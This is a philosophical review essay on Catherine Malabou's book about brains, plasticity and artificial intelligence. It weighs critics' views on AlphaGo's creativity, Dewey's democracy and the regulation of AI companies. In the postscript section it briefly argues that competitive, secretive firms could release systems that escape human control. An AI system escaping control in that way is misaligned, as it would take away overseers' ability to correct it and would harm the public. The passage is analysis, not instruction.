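The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler drew a similar distinction between calculation and the "improbable", something qualitative that calculation misses. Malabou replies that the contrast "does not hold" because algorithms can now simulate "noncalculation", by which she means spontaneity, creative freedom and emotion (p. 150). She mentions AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google DeepMind. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move that astonished the commentators. Its network, trained on human games, estimated the chance of a person playing that move at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo chose the move by calculation, and it helped win the game.

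This is good evidence that calculation can produce what people find improbable. Stiegler could answer that a one-in-ten-thousand move still has a probability, inside a game whose rules and goal nobody has questioned. A creative Go program also does not answer his main worry, which was about people. In Entitled Opinions, Bates explains that Stiegler had nothing against automatic behaviour itself. A pianist has to drill the fingers until they move by themselves before playing freely. Stiegler was troubled that industry and digital media now do the drilling, for their own ends, so that people have to learn to "dis-automatize" themselves. Malabou is close to Stiegler here, since she too wants to interrupt automaticity "so as to better emancipate automatisms" (p. 133).

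Malabou's favourite image of machine creativity, taken from Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, is a weaker example than AlphaGo. In the film, an inventor describes a Jackson Pollock drip painting as neither deliberate nor random. In a deleted scene, he reveals that he had an AI make an identical copy and then destroyed one of the two without knowing which. For Malabou, a machine that can reproduce such a work is, like the work itself, "neither truly programmed nor truly random" (p. 120). But a machine making an exact copy has no freedom, because the original determines where every drop goes.

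Erkan welcomes the book as "a keen revision" of Malabou's earlier account of plasticity, and reads the AlphaGo passage as extending "an irreducibly creative and aleatory subjectivity" to machines. Erkan compares this with Thomas Nagel's defence of subjective experience. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel argued that a complete objective description of a bat would still leave out what being a bat is like for the bat. That is a reason for caution about machines, since we cannot infer from an inventive move at Go whether there is anything it is like to be AlphaGo. Malabou also claims less than Erkan thinks. She grants machines creativity, which is different from subjectivity, and writes that "subjective" machines "are yet to be invented" (p. 88).

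Her talk of simulation is also open to an objection from the philosophy of mind, that simulating a process is not the same as having it. John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm gets nobody wet, and he saw no reason to think that a simulated mind would be a real one. The usual reply is that simulating some processes does amount to carrying them out. A program that simulates adding two numbers has added them, and one that simulates good chess plays good chess. If intelligence is a way of solving problems, as Dewey thought, it is probably like addition and chess, and Malabou can meet the objection. But emotion may be more like rain. Malabou includes "the directness of emotion" among the things that algorithms simulate (p. 150), so she needs an argument that machines feel something, and she does not give one.

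### Intelligence, cognition and sentience

Part of the difficulty is that Malabou uses the word "intelligence" in several senses. Angerer reviews her book alongside two others that focus on different terms. Hayles's *Unthought* (2017) is about cognition, most of which she thinks happens without consciousness. She divides the world into "cognizers", including people, other living things and technical systems, and "noncognizers", such as inorganic objects and material processes. Steven Shaviro's *Discognition* (2016), a set of essays built around science-fiction stories, puts sentience first. In Angerer's account of the book, a plant and a thermostat can both sense, though neither is conscious.

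A thermostat shares something with people by Shaviro's standard, but probably not by Malabou's, since it never departs from its routine. A homeostat does depart from its routine. Angerer does not rank the three concepts and would like to keep using all of them. For comparing brains and computers, however, Hayles's has a clear advantage, because it lets her say that both interpret information and act on it while leaving open whether the computer has any experience. Malabou's "intelligence" covers problem-solving, creativity and at times emotion, so evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence of the others.

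Hayles has since developed the idea. In Damiani's interview *When We Became Posthuman*, Hayles traced her book *Bacteria to AI* back to *Unthought* and described it as an attempt to rethink human cognition in relation to other kinds, including synthetic ones. San Serriffe's bookshop notice for *Bacteria to AI* describes a framework that includes bacteria, plants, animals, people and "some forms of artificial intelligence". The word "some" allows for differences between machines that Malabou's "structural identity" leaves out.

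## Whether the book is critical enough of AI and its owners

Malabou's political conclusion is that if brains and machines share a form of intelligence, it is "futile" to try to protect the "naturalness" of intelligence from technology (p. 115). She recommends what Heidegger called *Gelassenheit*, roughly composure or letting be. She thinks people should let natural and artificial intelligence develop together "without value judgment", though not without critical thought (p. 118). Her critics doubt that this attitude leaves enough room to criticise the companies that build AI.

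### Dewey's democracy, moved online

Malabou's alternative to resistance is what Dewey called "experimental democracy", in which citizens work together to apply his method of inquiry to public problems. She writes that this democracy today "takes the form of a virtual community" (p. 126). She takes the ideal of "collective intelligence" from Pierre Lévy, a philosopher of the internet. It means using computer networks to pool many people's skills instead of trying to build one very clever machine.

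Dewey's account of community is harder to apply online than Malabou suggests. In a passage she quotes, Dewey says that shared intelligence becomes public opinion only when it "circulates by word of mouth" in a local community (p. 110). Neighbours who meet about a polluted well can inspect the water, question each other and see next month whether the repair worked. Members of a global platform may be unable to do any of this together, and a company decides which messages each of them sees.

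Malabou sees part of the difficulty. She warns that "computer lobbies" are creating "new hegemonies" online (p. 127), and she quotes the philosopher Jacques Rancière's remark that the collective intelligence a system of domination produces "is only ever the intelligence of that system" (p. 128). She also suspects that online university courses increase the demand for insecure, temporary teaching jobs (p. 123). But she ends the discussion by asking how to resolve the tension, then turns to neuroscience in the humanities.

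Malabou criticizes herself most sharply at the start of the last chapter, where she imagines Bourdieu asking, "How can you be so naive?" (p. 97). His point would be that power shaped people's habits, and through them their brains, long before there were computers, so a plastic brain is easy to capture. Her example is the head of the French television group TF1, who in 2004 described what he sold to advertisers as "human-brain free time" (p. 98).

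Malabou accepts the rebuke but concludes from it that opposition to the automatization of intelligence is "destined to fail" (p. 99), since society was already turning people into automatons before AI. That doesn't follow. TF1 was selling particular viewers' attention to particular clients, and a government can limit advertising or a viewer can switch it off. The rebuke is a reason to ask who profits from people's plasticity, and Malabou hardly pursues that question before the postscript.

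### Fournier's objections

The French original of Fournier's review, *L'intelligence, toujours artificielle* (2018), covers the French edition. It is dated 19 January 2018, three months before Malabou signed the postscript, so Fournier could not have taken the postscript into account.

Fournier finds the book "very stimulating" but says it gives the impression that Malabou "believes too easily in the promises of AI", such as better treatment for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, less housework and safer jobs. He thinks a "neo-liberal performance logic" lies behind these promises and that AI strengthens it. He also worries that medicine will take over more of daily life and that personal data will not stay confidential. He thinks Malabou set these matters aside deliberately, and takes the word "their" in the French subtitle as a sign of her distance from them.

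At the end of her second chapter, Malabou asks what to do with "their blue brain" and is afraid of falling into "reactionary technophobia" (p. 95). "Their" can also be an accusation, because it implies that the artificial brain belongs to somebody else, which is close to Fournier's concern.

Malabou was also less trusting in the edition Fournier read than he suggests. Besides the passages on lobbies and online teaching, it included the conclusion, where she concedes that genetic fate may return in disguise (p. 144). She mentions the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the "increasing threat of eugenics" (p. 143), and fears a worldwide standardisation of thought. Her only answer to these dangers is the hope that *mètis* (Greek for cunning intelligence) "will always be ready". So Fournier is wrong if he means that she saw no danger, but he is right that she did not examine the economic interests behind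 these dangers.

Fournier's remaining objection is to what he says is Malabou's treatment of epigenetics as a chance to invent oneself and escape genetic fate. Fournier, who has co-written an article on genomics and nutrition, replies that epigenetics can be deterministic too, especially in medicine. Malabou's own example of the mice illustrates this, since the brown pups did not choose the mark that their mothers seem to have passed on. A doctor who reasoned the same way about people might tell a patient that his mother's diet had settled his risk of diabetes before he was born, which would leave him no freer than if a gene had settled it.

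By Fournier's own account, Malabou does not claim that people can make whatever they like of themselves, since the brain develops in constant interaction with the genes. But she moves too quickly from the discovery that genes do not determine everything to the hope that people can decide the rest for themselves.

Happe (2024), in *Plasticity and/as Race*, also doubts whether epigeneticists themselves claim the radical openness that Malabou finds in plasticity, because in humans their field mostly explains normal and expected development. Happe reports Malabou's reply that critics who see biology mainly as an instrument of control miss the power of its concepts to "animate and fuel resistance". The concepts may have that power, but a concept can inspire resistance without accurately describing how bodies develop.

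### The postscript's answer

In the postscript, Malabou says she has "not yet acknowledged" the danger of AI "clearly enough" (p. 146). She then places the danger "not with machines but with humans" (pp. 151-152), particularly the "pyromaniac firefighters" (p. 152) who profit from the technology they warn against. Her main example is Elon Musk, who predicted disaster from AI while promoting it. Later events support her criticism. Musk signed a public call for a pause in AI development in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

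Malabou is equally suspicious of friendlier owners. She praises "Building Global Community", which Mark Zuckerberg published on Facebook in 2017, but asks who its "we" includes, since Facebook alone decides what is good for its users (pp. 156-157). She also notes that Google's specialists "do not share all their secrets" (p. 158), although Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company called for AI research in "open labs" and Google gave away TensorFlow, its software library for building AI.

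Malabou's answer to such people is "to lose control of intelligence intelligently" (p. 153). She wants those in charge to give up their competitive power voluntarily and let a global community make decisions together. She distinguishes this loss of control from the familiar fear that machines will escape human control, which she dismisses as "a science-fiction scenario that makes no sense".

She supports the dismissal with little more than the motives of the people who spread the fear, but a warning can be correct even if the person giving it has a selfish reason. Her own account of the industry makes the warning more plausible, because companies that compete in secret have a reason to release systems before they understand them. A machine could then escape control because of the human failings she describes.

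Malabou starts her legal proposals from a resolution on robotics that the European Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017 (pp. 159-160). Parliament asked for a common definition of "smart robots", a European agency of technical and ethical experts, and codes of conduct for engineers and those who review the ethics of their research. It also wanted schools to prepare pupils for an economy full of robots. Malabou would add "systematic consultation with cybercitizens" about taxes, forms of employment and a universal income (p. 161).

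The resolution is a strange model for someone worried about Facebook, because its rules would not have covered the algorithms that select what Facebook's users see. The definition that Malabou summarises requires a smart robot to have "a physical medium" (p. 159). She also leaves out the resolution's most disputed idea, that advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. If a delivery robot were liable for knocking somebody down, its manufacturer might not be. Anyone who thinks that "the danger of machines is human" had good reason to oppose this idea, and more than 150 experts published an open letter against it in April 2018, the month in which Malabou signed the postscript.

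In the postscript, Malabou answers Fournier's complaint about economic interests fairly well, since she names owners and accuses them of seeking "profit" and "domination" (p. 153). She now distrusts what the owners say about the dangers of AI, but she still trusts what its makers say it can do. She calls neuromorphic computing one of the most promising trends in the field, and supports this with a news item about a university's own engineers (p. 147). She also writes that the "experts all agree" that AlphaGo showed some creativity (p. 150). She gives privacy one sentence, on Cambridge Analytica, the firm that harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns, and does not return to the medical uses of epigenetics.

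### Consultation, votes and laws

Angerer agrees with Malabou that people will have to hand over some intelligence to machines, and that they should do it intelligently. But Angerer objects that Malabou's account of how to do this stays within the usual political frame of control, intervention and law. Angerer adds that the ending sounds a little like a pre-emptive defence by a philosopher who has left safe ground and can now lapse into commonplaces.

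Laws may well be what AI needs, even if proposing them is commonplace. The greater weakness is that Malabou's two remedies, laws and the voluntary surrender of power, conflict. If a law forces companies to give up power, they haven't done so voluntarily, and the state gains some of the control they lose. Malabou could rely on the companies' goodwill instead, but she has just spent several pages explaining why nobody should expect it. She anticipates the complaint that she wants to "control the lack of control" and answers that "only a new mindset" can break the loop (p. 161), but she doesn't say how the owners of AI would acquire one.

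Angerer thinks that neither the European Union nor political parties can organise the change alone, and points to the German YouTuber Rezo. His video became widely known in 2019 when the leader of the Christian Democrats criticised it after her party's poor result in the European election. Malabou also wants regulation to go "beyond instances of institutional decision making" (p. 161), so she and Angerer are closer than the criticism suggests. Rezo is a limited example, though, because he reached the public without a party's help but on a platform that belongs to Google.

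Erkan reads the same pages much more favourably, saying that Malabou wants legislation on algorithms to be open, communal and "voted upon by the masses", and no longer settled covertly by the companies that benefit. Her proposal is less definite than that. She writes of consultation, and of online networks of mutual help that should become "instances of true decision making" (p. 162), but she does not describe a vote, say who could call one or explain what would happen if a company ignored the result.

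Facebook had tried something similar. From 2009 its users could vote on changes to its rules, but the result was binding only if 30% of them took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 of roughly a billion users voted, and 88% of those voters opposed the company's proposed changes. Because turnout was below 0.1%, Facebook went ahead, and one of the changes abolished the votes. Participation failed partly because few users cared enough to vote and partly because the company had written the voting rules. A public body might have set a lower threshold, but it would still have needed to interest people in a long document about data policy.

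Erkan gives the more encouraging example of San Francisco, whose elected supervisors banned the city's police from using facial recognition in 2019. They were deciding about one specific technology and could enforce their decision. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, responded to such bans by asking governments for regulation instead, which suggests that a ban can threaten an owner of AI more than regulation does. Erkan also cites the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI as legislation, but they were voluntary. San Francisco's ban is better evidence that democratic decisions about AI are possible, although it was an ordinary local law passed by representatives, the sort of politics that Angerer finds too familiar.

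### Malabou on AI since 2019

Malabou's later remarks do not make her proposals much clearer. In a 2020 interview with Grau and Olivier Zahm for *Purple* magazine, Zahm suggested that anarchy might be an answer to machines that control and manipulate people. Malabou replied that the matter was "ambiguous", because people's dealings with these machines are "totally horizontal". Her examples were Uber and Airbnb, which she said "have no central control".

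This is hard to reconcile with the postscript, where she approvingly quotes a complaint about the "extreme centralization" of online platforms (p. 157). It is also wrong about Uber, which sets fares, assigns passengers to drivers and can close a driver's account. When Zahm objected that technical control remained, she agreed that one of the most urgent political questions was whether people could act on it "through horizontal structures". She then said that consumers "have the power in their hands" without realising it, a more hopeful view than she took of Facebook's users in 2018.

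By 2022, when her book on anarchism and philosophy came out in France, Malabou was distinguishing several kinds of anarchism, including "cyber-anarchism", an anarchism of the market and an "anarchist turn" in capitalism. The reviewer for La Vie des idées (2023), the journal that had published Fournier, could not keep track of them all and suspected "a certain conceptual disorder". But the distinctions address a weakness of the interview, where she had used the same word for both a commune and a taxi company. The title of a journal article, *Effective altruism in between right-wing and left-wing anarchisms* (2022), also separates two political directions that an attack on central power can take.

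Malabou's view of the relation between brain and machine has changed less. In *Epigenetic Mimesis*, a chapter published in October 2023, she writes that AI "does not 'copy' the brain", but adds that this does not make the brain inimitable. She says she has put a lot of effort into finding a better concept of imitation and is still looking for one. She maintains that there is an "epigenetic turn" in computing and cites recent technology as support.

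Malabou discussed AI again, among other subjects, on two podcasts: Crisis and Critique's *Philosophy and its Other Scene(s)* (2024), recorded with the philosopher Frank Ruda, and Disintegrator's *Spirit* (2025). Disintegrator's hosts describe a conversation that moved from AI to education, anarchism and feminism, with autonomy as the common theme.
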